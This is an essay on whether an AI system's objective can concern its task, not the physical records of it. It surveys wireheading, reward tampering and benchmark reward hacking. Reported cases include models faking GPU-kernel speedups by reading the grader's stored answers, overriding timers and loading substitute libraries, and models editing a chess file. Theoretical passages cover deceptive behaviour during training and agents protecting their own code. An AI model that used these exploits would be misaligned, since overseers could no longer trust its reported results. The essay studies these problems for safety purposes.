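# Can an AI System's Objective Be Confined to Its Task When the Task Exists as Physical States?

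## The game, its record and the question

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Part of it concerns abstract tasks, like winning at chess, getting a high score or writing a program with correct output. A computer can work on such a task only through physical states that represent it, such as charges in memory, text in a file or light from a screen. Designers usually want the system's objective to be about the task. But training can reward only what some piece of hardware registers, and the system might learn an objective about that instead.

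Take a chess position with nine pieces. White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and moving the rook to e8 gives checkmate, because Black's own pawns block the king's way out. On a wooden board this position is nine carved pieces. In a file it can be one line of text in Forsyth–Edwards Notation, a shorthand that grew out of a system the Scottish journalist David Forsyth published in 1883:

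`6k1/5ppp/8/8/8/8/5PPP/4R1K1 w - - 0 1`

A chess program may store the position in memory as an array with a slot for each square, or as a set of 64-bit words in which each bit stands for a square. Programs often keep both for speed. On a screen, the position is a grid of coloured pixels. The forms also differ in the information they carry. The "w" in the line of text means that White is to move, and the first dash means that neither side may castle, but the wooden board shows neither fact.

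A system trained to win plays the rook to e8. The text changes, bits flip and pixels change colour at almost the same time. In ordinary play, nobody needs to ask which of these changes the system was trying to bring about. The question matters once the system can do more than make legal moves. A program with write access to the file could add a line describing the mated king without moving the rook. The file would then contain a checkmate, but it is not obvious what else would have to be true for White to have won.

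The *task variable* is the abstract quantity the task is about, here the position or the result of the game. A *record* is any physical state that stores or shows it, and the *substrate* is all the hardware and software on which the task runs, including the records. An *encoding map* is the function from a physical state to the position it represents, if any. *Tampering* means changing a record, or the process that reads it, instead of changing the task variable by the intended means. A *separating case* is a situation in which the task variable and its record differ, as they do after someone edits the file. An objective is *task-scoped* if its value depends only on the task variable, not on how it is recorded. The question is whether a trained system can have such an objective, and how anyone would know.

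### What training produces

In reinforcement learning, as the University of Illinois teaches it, a designer places an algorithm in an environment where it must learn to maximise its expected reward. The reward is a number that code computes, such as +1 for winning a game. Training adjusts the system's *policy*, its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes, so that actions leading to high reward become more likely. Many game programs also have a *planner*, which tries out sequences of moves in a model of the game and compares their outcomes.

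Once training ends, a designer can delete the reward code and the system will play exactly as before, so the reward cannot steer it from then on. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call the criterion that training uses to choose between systems the base objective. They count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. When training produces an optimizer, they call this internal objective its mesa-objective ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta").

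Many trained systems have no mesa-objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, and a network might play decent chess by relying on many learned habits. Hubinger and colleagues therefore also define a behavioral objective, which is the objective a perfect observer would infer from the system's behaviour. For a system that does not search, this may be no more informative than "do what this system does". Here, *learned objective* means what a trained system actually pursues, which is its mesa-objective if it has one and otherwise whatever consistent direction its behaviour has.

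The learned objective can differ from the base objective without anyone noticing. In the paper's toy example, designers train an agent on mazes and reward it for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical reward. Only a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors would distinguish them. In chess, a won game corresponds to the door, and an entry in the results file corresponds to the colour. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger calls this a problem of unidentifiability, in which two systems can act alike throughout training and still generalise differently. Which one training produces depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to favour some internal solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

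Games are easier than many tasks in that success is clearly defined. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) points out that Atari games come with a score and board games with a clear winner, whereas tasks like answering emails or running a business come with no reward function. The rules of chess define a win exactly. But games are harder in another way. If someone asks a system to order food, the result is a meal, which is separate from the entry in the order database. A game of chess between two programs leaves only states of the computer. An objective about "the real game" has to pick out some of those states, or some pattern in them, and ignore the rest.

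The answer bears on proposals to make AI safe by keeping tasks small. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues for many services with bounded tasks in place of one general agent. His example is translation, which maps input text to output text in separate episodes. He argues that a translator could draw on deep knowledge of history or chemistry without having the kind of open-ended goals that call for self-preservation or more resources. This argument concerns how far a task extends in time and scope. It does not settle whether the system's objective concerns the quality of the translation or the number that a scoring program assigns to it, which many things besides good translation can change.

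### AlphaGo and AlphaGo++

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) describes a game-playing system in two ways. He begins with experiments from the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains until they collapsed. Short-circuiting reward in this way is called *wireheading*. Could AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, do the same with its reward?

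AlphaGo's world, as Russell describes it, consists of 361 points, each empty or holding a black or white stone. Its only actions are to place stones. Its model of the world does not include the computer it runs on, the code that determines who has won, or the fact that its training opponent is a version of itself. As in the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside this world. In AlphaGo's model, no action affects the code that generates the reward, so the only way to get +1 is to win.

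Russell thinks this safety depends on the artificial separation between the program and its surroundings and on the program's limited intelligence. So he imagines AlphaGo++, a system closer to human-level design. It rejects the hypothesis that the board is all there is, because that leaves too much unexplained, such as what physics supports its own decisions and where its opponent's moves come from. Through experiments, AlphaGo++ works out the laws of the computer and of its own code, and concludes that such a machine is hard to explain unless other beings exist. It tries out patterns of stones in case those beings can read them. Eventually it communicates with them and persuades them to reprogram its reward signal to always be +1.

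The early steps require that the system be under some pressure to explain its surroundings and have a channel to the outside. Training on Go alone supplies that pressure only if a theory of the computer improves play or raises reward. In the story, the channel is people who watch the board and respond to it. If both requirements are met, AlphaGo++ *could* get at its reward signal. Whether it *would* depends on a condition Russell states, that its designers built it to maximise the reward signal. If its learned objective were about games of Go, reprogramming the signal would not win it any games. Russell's own remedy, which treats the signal as evidence about the reward and not as the reward itself, relies on the same difference between the signal and the objective.

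A few pages later, Russell doubts that even the real AlphaGo has the purpose of winning. When its search finds that the opponent can force a win, AlphaGo picks moves more or less at random and sets no traps, because it assumes the opponent will play perfectly. In positions too hard to calculate, it sometimes makes losing mistakes, and its behaviour there might match that of a machine built to give its opponent an exciting game. Russell prefers to call AlphaGo the result of an imperfect training process that rewarded winning. He says arguments that start from "suppose that robot R has purpose P" are fine for intuition but cannot yield theorems about real machines. AlphaGo++ is an argument of that kind. It shows what would follow if a system had an objective about the signal, but leaves open whether training on Go would produce that objective.

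### Staying switched on, and what counts as a win

Chess robots have a longer history in this literature, mostly in connection with a different worry. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will try to protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, whatever their goals. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies this argument to a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, and its utility function includes no penalty for harming that person. It also has reason to break into other machines, because more computing power would improve its play. It would even resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

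This is an instrumental question about what a system would do as a means to winning, and it assumes that we know what winning is. Omohundro raises the question of identity, or what counts as winning, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation. Somewhere inside a chess robot there will be a register that counts the games it has won. If the designer makes the utility function "make this register as big as possible", a sub-program can increment the register without the robot playing chess. Omohundro advises tying utility to what happens in the world instead of to the register.

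Answering one question does not answer the other. A robot that cares only about real games has reason to stay switched on, and so does a robot that cares only about its register, since someone might reset the register while the robot is off. We could not tell which kind a robot was by watching it guard its power cable. A system that plays a single game and then stops, with no reason to go on existing, could still have the wrong idea of what counts as winning that game. The rest of the discussion concerns identity.

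Omohundro's advice to base the objective on "what happens in the world" is sound for a robot that moves wooden pieces in a room. It helps less with a program that plays inside a computer, because the memory cells that hold the position are as much a part of the world as the register that counts the wins. If incrementing the register is cheating, then presumably so is flipping the bits that place the black king. But a legal move also flips bits. Legal moves must therefore differ from cheating either in how the change comes about or in which states we agree to read as a position, and we can't determine which from Omohundro's advice.

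*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, argues that the whole problem is a confusion, because a chess program's goals have meaning only within the search space its designers gave it. On this view, a plan that goes outside chess is impossible by definition, however much computing power the program has. The post extends this argument to neural networks and every other current technique.

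For a classical chess program this seems right. Its planner runs on a *rules engine*, fixed code that computes the legal moves and their results, and its search never includes the action "edit the file". But the argument assumes that the designers defined the space of strategies. The post concedes that if a system's available strategies go beyond the game, we should expect the tactics Omohundro describes, and compares this to teaching chess to a military drone. An agent that plays chess through a command line is in that position from the start. So is a system that learned its model of consequences in training, if that model covers files and processes as well as pieces. Whether game-playing networks represent such things is an empirical question.

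### What a task-scoped objective has to do

Most of the trouble with the phrase "an objective about the game itself" comes from treating it as if it were already a specification. To be one, it has to meet three requirements.

An objective about chess has to define what counts as winning even when the game and its record differ. Suppose the power fails after White's mating move but before the program writes the result to its file, or a display bug shows the rook on the wrong square. A chess player would say that White won the first game and that the bug didn't change the second. A forged line in the file is harder to handle. It describes the same position as a line that White earned, so an objective that depends only on the current position values the two equally. To rule out the forgery, "winning" has to refer to a sequence of legal moves by two players, but records of that sequence can also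 be forged. An objective that doesn't cover this case, or that rewards the forgery, is not yet about chess in the sense its designer intended.

Training also has to be able to select an objective about the game over one about the file. If the file and the game agree in every training example, both objectives get the same reward, and which one the system learns depends on inductive bias. Adding examples in which they disagree helps only if the reward in those examples comes from something other than the corrupted record. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives a small example of what can happen when the reward comes from a record the system controls. Two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, graded their own work on three tasks. When the grades set the reward, they rose substantially with no matching gain in accuracy, most of all on ambiguous tasks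 like summarisation. Cutting the link between grade and reward reduced the inflation, though some overconfidence could remain. These are small models, and a habit of generous grading is not yet an objective about grades.

An assessor also has to be able to check which objective the system has. Good play is not evidence for either objective, since both produce it. The assessor can construct cases where the two objectives lead to different behavior and watch what the system does, or look inside the system for the criterion its search uses, if it has one. On AXRP, Hubinger describes a limit to watching. In his maze example, a green arrow marks the exit during training, and a system has learned to seek the arrow. If that system can also predict that training will modify it for heading to the arrow when the arrow and the exit are in different places, it has reason to head for the exit until training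 is over. A chess system in the same situation would not alter the file for as long as it expected someone to compare the file with the game.

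## Listing every physical record of the task variable

Anyone who plans to compare the file with the game has to know which file to look at, and whether the computer holds other copies. So the first job is an inventory. For each quantity the task depends on, it asks:

1. Where does the computer store this quantity, counting temporary copies?
2. What code or hardware computes it?
3. What reads it, and what happens as a result?
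4. What can write to it, whether or not anyone intended that?
5. Which of these places can the system's own actions reach?

The last question is easy for a chess program that can only return a move. It is much harder for a system that writes code, because its actions include everything the code can do. Language models with command-line access have edited the file that stored a chess game they were losing. A list based on the rules of chess would not have included that file.

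### A benchmark for GPU code

A *kernel* is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Faster kernels make AI systems cheaper to run, so several groups use language models to write them. The standard test is KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from Stanford. In each task, the model is given an operation written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and has to write a kernel that computes the same thing faster. The grader runs the PyTorch version and the new kernel on the same random inputs and checks that the results agree within a tolerance. It then times both programs. The speedup is PyTorch's time divided by the kernel's.

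This task has two variables, whether the kernel computes the right function and how long it takes. The grader stores both indirectly, as the outcome of a comparison on a few inputs and the difference between two clock readings. The main processor puts work for the GPU in a queue, called a stream, and carries on without waiting. Unless the grader waits for the GPU to finish before taking the second clock reading, it measures only the time taken to hand over the work.

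| What the grader relies on | What it is for | How the kernel's code can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | Both programs run on them | Work only for the sizes or values tested |
| PyTorch's result in GPU memory | The standard for the comparison | Ask for new memory and receive the block that still holds the result |
| The kernel's own result | The grader compares it with PyTorch's | Save a correct result during the check and return it during the timing |
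| Timing functions | They report the elapsed time | Replace them, if both programs share a process |
| The timed stream | It shows when the work has finished | Run the work on another stream |
| PyTorch's running time | The other half of the speedup | Nothing to change, but a badly written PyTorch version inflates the ratio |

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later kernel benchmark, counted how often AI agents used such routes. It rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. Of these, 134 overrode the timing functions to report artificially low times, 100 hid work on a stream that the timer didn't measure, and 67 replayed saved results. The largest group, 259 submissions, did its arithmetic at a lower precision than the task required and converted the answer back at the end. Those kernels didn't tamper with any record, and they passed the comparison because it tolerates small errors. That tolerance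 is part of the encoding map because it determines which outputs stand for "correct".

Once the list exists, a designer can reduce the number of records that the kernel can reach. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timer and its accuracy test in separate processes, where the kernel's code cannot modify them. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for Ascend processors, lists the open surfaces in the benchmark's specification. It gives credit for speed only when the evaluator can validate the output and attribute the measured time to the submitted kernel.

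The clock can also be checked without a complete list, by comparing the reported time with the shortest time the hardware allows. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* calculates this minimum for multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices on an Nvidia H100. The operation takes about 2 × 4096³, or 137 billion, arithmetic steps, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision in question, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data to and from memory needs at least 0.029 milliseconds, so arithmetic sets the limit. If the grader reports a shorter time, the measurement is wrong, even if no one can identify the cause. But the check misses any error that leaves the reported time above the limit, such as a two-millisecond kernel that appears to take one.

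### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that uses language models and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. In *The AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), Lange, Prasad and colleagues report speedups on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. The median speedup among those 186 was 1.52 times, and a few operations ran at least 50 times faster. Sakana advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times for common operations.

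Sakana knew that the system might cheat. It had already thrown out some early results in which the system reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run, according to Halfacree (2025) in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Then a Twitter user, @main_horse, tested the published kernels and found another exploit, which used the grader's memory to avoid the correctness check. Sakana apologised within days. It said in its statement that the exploit occurred in "a number of cases", while the amended paper gives the figure as a small percentage.

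KernelBench's makers describe an exploit of this type in which the generated kernel does nothing. The grader reads the kernel's output from the same region of memory that PyTorch's result occupied, finds the right numbers there and passes the kernel. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that KernelBench runs the PyTorch version first, so the correct answer already exists by the time the generated code starts.

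An inventory could easily miss this, because the grader's source code has a separately named variable for each result. But freeing a block of memory only marks it as available, and the old contents stay until something overwrites them. A list of the program's variables is also a list of abstractions, and the exploit worked below that level, in the memory itself.

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues reported in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that a revised system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks they considered flawed. This was a new run with newer models, so 1.49 is not a corrected version of February's median of 1.52. The drop from 3.13 does show how much of an apparent gain can come from flawed tasks.

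Two kernels printed in the September paper achieved large speedups without tampering with anything, because the tasks were poorly chosen. One multiplies by a diagonal matrix 51 times faster than PyTorch, which the paper attributes to an inefficient PyTorch version. The same operation had supplied one of February's headline gains. The other kernel is almost 124 times faster and always returns the same constant. That constant is the correct answer, because the task applies softmax to a single value, which always gives 1, and the remaining steps (a tanh function and a fixed scaling factor) turn that 1 into the same number every time. Even a perfect inventory of memory and clocks would have revealed no tampering in either case.

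### The grader's answer, and later cases

METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, found the same two weak points in its own tests and reported them in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). NIST, the US standards institute, explains reward hacking as converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. On one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel. The code it submitted searched back through the functions that had called it until it found the answer the grader had computed, and returned that. It also disabled the function that makes the timer wait for the GPU. The answer and the function were both in the same Python process as the submission, and in Python almost any code can inspect or replace almost anything else in its process.

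METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on one suite of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a larger suite of more general tasks. It suggested that this was partly because models could see the scoring code in the first suite. So what a system can read matters as well as what it can write. In another METR task, models were supposed to speed up a training script without changing its result, but they copied the finished reference model instead of training one. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* repeated this independently and found that the model still copied the reference model when the prompt said that copying was not allowed.

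Sometimes the list omits the program under test. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a benchmark in which o3 had to make NumPy, a numerical library, run faster. o3 wrote a start-up file that made Python load a different copy of NumPy from elsewhere on the machine, and put optimised functions into that copy. The clock was accurate and the functions ran, but the grader never timed the code it was supposed to time.

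Most cases from 2026 involve answers left within the model's reach. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on security puzzles in which a secret string proves that the solver got in. Some models looked up published solutions, and some read the string from the test infrastructure's files. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating. Stern instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards the infrastructure. Cursor, a coding tool company, reran the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro after closing off routes to leaked answers. Claude Opus 4.8 Max lost 14.1 points and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7, but the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one. An inventory can therefore go out of date even if the test stays the same, because a newer model may use something that an older one left alone.

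The newest models seem to cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports almost no cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in most environments of one benchmark. But on a separate speed task with known flaws, the model did an unusual amount of its work outside the function that the grader timed, which is another form of the hidden stream.

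Auditors have responded by reading the code as well as the scores. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used a fairer PyTorch baseline and hidden tests, and still had two language models examine each of the 453 kernels that passed with a speedup. KernelBench's developers recommend inspecting any high-scoring output by hand, since new exploits appear after each patch and are often harder to detect.

### A count in Schaerbeek

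A record can also become wrong without anyone trying to change it. On 18 May 2003, Belgium held an election in which many people voted by computer. At 11.30 that night, officials in Schaerbeek, a municipality in Brussels, noticed that a candidate had more personal votes than their whole party list, which is impossible. The experts who monitored the voting reported what followed to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives.

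The experts traced the error to one polling station and recounted its votes from the magnetic cards on which voters had recorded their choices. The recount gave the candidate exactly 4,096 fewer votes. That is 2¹², the value of the thirteenth binary digit of a counter, so a single bit changing from 0 to 1 would explain the difference. The experts found no instruction in the source code that could have caused the error and no fault in the computer, and they could not reproduce the error. They concluded that a bit in the computer's memory had very probably flipped spontaneously. Popular accounts often blame a cosmic ray, but the experts' report does not.

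This system has at least three physical records of each vote: the card, a copy of its contents in memory, and the counter. When the station closed, the software read the copies and increased the counters, but it did not recount or cross-check. Officials noticed the error only because it broke a rule relating two totals. If the fourth bit had flipped instead, the candidate would have gained eight votes, and probably nobody would have looked. The cards made the correction possible because they were a separate physical record that the flipped bit could not affect. An inventory is therefore more useful if it notes, for each record, which others would still be right if that one were wrong.

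Programs can cause flips like this on purpose. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel, showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. The technique, called *rowhammer*, needs no permission to write to those rows, so an inventory based on the operating system's permissions would list them as safe.

### Games that write to their own memory

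Even ordinary game controls can let a player run new code on a console. *Super Mario World*, a 1990 Super Nintendo game, has bugs that let a player make the console's processor treat game data as instructions. In 2016 the player SethBling used them by hand on an unmodified console, with only button presses that any player could make. By moving Mario to exact positions, he wrote a 331-byte program into memory that turned the game into a version of *Flappy Bird*.

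The Utrecht post's claim that a plan outside the game is impossible by definition holds if the game is defined by its rules. But if a system searches over button presses in the actual program, its search space includes whatever the program does in response, including bugs. A rules engine without such bugs would keep the search inside the game, but someone has to establish that it has none. Evolutionary programs have found such bugs by trial and error, without any model of what a computer is.

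Tom Murphy VII's *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings and Time Travel* (2013) describes a game player whose objective was about memory from the start. The Nintendo Entertainment System has 2,048 bytes of working memory. Murphy's first program analyzed a recording of a person playing and looked for lists of bytes whose values tended to rise as the game went on. It compared these lists the way one compares words in a dictionary, by the first byte, then by the second if the first was equal, and so on. For example, a list with the level number first and Mario's horizontal position second would rise as a player advances. A second program, which was not told what any byte meant, then tried out button presses in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and chose those that made the lists rise.

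It played the start of *Super Mario Bros.* well. It stacked pieces badly in *Tetris*, and just before the stack reached the top, it paused the game and left it paused.

The pause falsified nothing, although people often tell this as a story about cheating. The program had earned the points in memory, and a player who cared only about never losing would also have had a reason to pause. But the case does show an objective with no term for the game. If the search had found a glitch that wrote a large number into the right byte, the program would have counted that number exactly as it counted an earned score. We know this objective without any tests because Murphy published the method that produces it, but nobody can look up a trained network's objective this way.

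### Side channels

In *Human Compatible*, Russell warns that proofs about programs assume a digital system, but programs run on physical computers. A computer takes time, draws power, and gives off heat and radio waves, and each of these can carry information about what it is computing. Engineers call such an unplanned route a *side channel*. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out the secret keys of mathematically sound ciphers by measuring how long a computer took to use the keys, which the mathematics did not account for.

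Side channels matter to an inventory mainly because they affect what a system can read. Suppose a grader keeps its answers in a process that the submission cannot open, but stops checking at the first wrong digit. A submission that can measure how long the grader takes could find the answer one digit at a time, even if all the permissions are correct. No finite list rules out every physical route, so a designer has to decide which ones are worth closing for a given system.

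### Proof checkers

Formal proof checking is the best existing example of a well-guarded record. The task variable is whether a proof is valid, and the record is a program's acceptance of the proof. In Lean, a widely used language for computer-checked mathematics, a person or an AI system writes the proof using large, complicated tools that search for the steps. Nobody has to trust those tools, because they must output a complete proof in a simple formal language, and a much smaller program, the *kernel* (unrelated to GPU kernels), checks every step. If a bug in the search tools produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it.

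Two further safeguards cover what the kernel leaves open. A Lean file can run code while the computer processes it, and that code can insert a theorem into Lean's store of results without the kernel checking it. Anyone who has listed what can write to that store will find this route. The first safeguard is to recheck every stored result with the kernel, or with a separate checker written by other people. The second is a command that prints every assumption behind a theorem. The list includes Lean's placeholder for a missing proof if the author used it to fill a gap. It also shows whether part of the proof relies on running compiled code, in which case the reader must also trust the compiler.

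A proof that passes these checks is correct. The grader of GPU code can't offer a comparable guarantee, partly because it is less well engineered, but also because it tests a kernel on only a sample of inputs, whereas a proof covers every case in its theorem. A system can also cheat the grader by copying its stored answer or distorting its time measurements. A proof checker has no stored answer or clock, so a system that reads all of its source code still has to produce a proof. The full proof also remains available, so anyone who suspects a flipped bit can check it again on another machine.

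The last record to list is the formal statement of the theorem. Lean's kernel verifies that the proof proves the statement in the file, but that statement is itself a record of what a mathematician had in mind. If someone writes a definition that no object satisfies, a theorem about all such objects is true and easy to prove. Lean will correctly accept the proof, and a person has to read the definition to notice the problem.

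## Deciding whether to model the task as outside the agent's world

A designer who has listed the records can try to keep them all out of the system's reach. If that succeeds, the designer can accurately model the system's actions as changing records only through legal moves. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning often has this form. Researchers call this kind of model *Cartesian*, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because it puts the agent outside the world it acts on.

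### Chess as a Markov decision process

A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward on each transition, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) defines it. Take the position in which White mates by moving the rook from e1 to e8. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The agent observes the state *s*, which is the position.
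2. It picks an action *a* from the legal moves, here the rook to e8.
3. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state *s′*, counting the opponent's reply. Black has no legal reply here, so there is only one *s′*.
4. A reward function R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) returns 1, because *s′* is a win for White.

The best policy is the one with the highest expected total of these rewards. As in Russell's account of AlphaGo, no action can change the reward function R, because R is not part of any state. R is part of the problem's definition, as is the rule for adding up the rewards.

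In this model, an objective about the position is the same as an objective about the file that stores it, because the model doesn't represent the file separately. The symbol *s* stands for the position, the agent's observation and the input to the reward function.

A larger model can separate them by making each state a pair (*x*, *y*), where *x* is the position and *y* is the line in the file, and adding an action that edits *y*. The designer then has to choose whether the reward depends on *x* or *y*. But R still reads *x* perfectly from outside the model, whereas on a real machine *x* is also stored somewhere and some code reads it. The designer could add that storage and code to the state as well, but the reward function would still be outside the model, however large the model became.

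A Markov decision process can also be wrong about the machine it models. Suppose a designer trains a network by trial and error on a computer where one unusual output corrupts the results file in the network's favour. Training will make that output more likely because it earned reward, even though the designer's process contains no action that corrupts the file. The boundary between agent and environment is also a choice. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each agent divides itself from its environment in its own way, so a different agent on the same computer may need a different boundary.

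### AIXI

The chess process assumes that the designer knows the rules. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he proposed in 2000, is an idealised agent that has to learn the rules of whatever environment it meets. At each step it sends out an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. It chooses its action at step *k*, with a last step *m* in view, by this formula:

```
aₖ = argmax_aₖ Σ_oₖrₖ … max_aₘ Σ_oₘrₘ [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))
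```

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letter *q* ranges over all programs that would output this sequence of observations and rewards given these actions as input. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment, and its weight halves with every extra bit of its length ℓ(*q*). The bracket adds up the rewards in one possible future. The sums average over what the environment might send, and the maxima, which alternate with them, select the best action at each step, working back to the present.

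AIXI has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, under the assumptions listed in *From AGI to ASI* (2026): the environment is computable, the prior favours simple environments, and there is either a fixed time horizon or a discount on later rewards. AIXI is not computable, so nobody can run it.

AIXI's boundary protects less than the boundary in the chess process. AIXI is outside its environment, but its reward comes from that environment, which can be any program, including one that simulates a computer with a results file. Suppose two programs fit all of AIXI's observations so far. Reward follows a win on the board in program A and the contents of the file in program B. B is ten bits longer, so it has 1/1,024 of A's weight. Suppose also that AIXI wins half its games, has 10,000 left to play, and has some action that edits the file. If B is right, editing would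 gain the reward of about 5,000 extra wins. Weighted by B's probability, the expected gain is almost 5 wins, while trying the edit loses at most one game. On these numbers, AIXI tries the edit.

If the edit works, AIXI will keep editing. Its formula has no symbol for the game behind the observations, so a real win and a forged one have the same value if they produce the same observation *o* and reward *r*.

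### A player inside the game

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to explain what AIXI leaves out. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he doesn't have to think about himself, because nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts. She has no well-defined screen or controller, and she can reason about and modify herself. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like her *embedded*.

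AIXI's formula fits Alexei, but most of its parts don't work for Emmy. The sum over programs requires room for a complete hypothesis about the world, and Emmy can't fit one. Even without a complete hypothesis, a Bayesian predictor keeps one guarantee, which is that its total prediction loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in its prior by at most a fixed amount that depends on the hypothesis's initial weight. But this guarantee covers only predictions, and the known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume that the true environment is in the prior.

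The maximum over actions requires an outcome for every action, including those the agent will not take. If Emmy already knows that she will not take an action, its probability is zero, and the usual formula for what would follow from it divides zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant show how this problem can lead a program to choose $5 over $10. The program searches for proofs about what each choice would pay, and takes the $5 only if it can prove that the $5 pays more. If it proved the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", it would take the $5. The sentence would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. The program can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this sentence is provable, it is true" can also prove the sentence. So, given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes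 the $5.

The most important thing a chess program loses by being embedded in its world is a clean input channel. AIXI receives its observations *o* and rewards *r* through a channel that it cannot reach directly. An embedded program may read the position from a file that it can also write to, and receive its reward from code in the same memory. If programmers reward AIXI by pressing a button, Demski and Garrabrant expect it to try to take control of the button, much as Russell's AlphaGo++ tries to control its reward signal.

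### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) works out which AIXI-like agents would alter their own inputs if they could. It splits the environment into an inner environment, which produces observations, and a *delusion box*, which passes them to the agent. Each action consists of a move in the inner environment and a program for the box to run on the next observation. At the start, the box leaves observations unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the box's program, so it cannot penalize the agent for using the box.

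They compared four agents that differ in what they maximise and in how they weight the future.

The *reward-seeking* agent's utility is the reward number in each observation, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let *P* be its probability that the box exists and *r̄* the reward it expects per step if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Honest play is worth at most 1 − *P*(1 − *r̄*), which assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore switches to using the box by the time *P* passes 1/(2 − *r̄*). This threshold is two-thirds for an agent that expects 0.5 and about 91% for one that expects 0.9.

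The *goal-seeking* agent receives utility only once, when its observations meet some condition. The utility starts at 1 and halves with each step of delay, so the agent programs the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that meets the condition. If meeting the condition honestly takes 30 steps and faking it takes one, the agent will use the box even if it assigns only a one in 500 million probability to the box existing.

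The *prediction-seeking* agent gets 1 for each observation it predicts correctly, so it has the box produce observations that are easy to predict. Like the goal-seeker, it has to replace its observations and can then no longer see the real environment, whereas the reward-seeker can change the reward and leave its other observations intact.

The *knowledge-seeking* agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. The box shows the agent only what the agent programmed, so the agent learns nothing about the inner environment from it. Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal version of this agent will not consistently use the box.

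The paper presents these results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems, but the reasoning for the first two agents is simple and hard to fault. It doesn't show that goal-directed agents in general delude themselves, because all four utilities depend on the history of actions and observations, and the goal-seeker's goal is by definition a condition on what it observes. In chess, that goal would be "my input shows a checkmate", which is about a record even before the delusion box is introduced. Bill Hibbard's reply, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the environment instead. This needs an accurate model, though he adds that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. The knowledge-seeker wouldn't help someone designing a chess agent, since it would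 play only as long as chess taught it something.

In a second stage, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In their simplified case, the code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and receives no reward. The optimal reward-seeker then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code, because the box already gives it the maximum reward at every step and it can do worse only by losing its code. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which protects itself in order to win more games, this agent would have no reason to play any.

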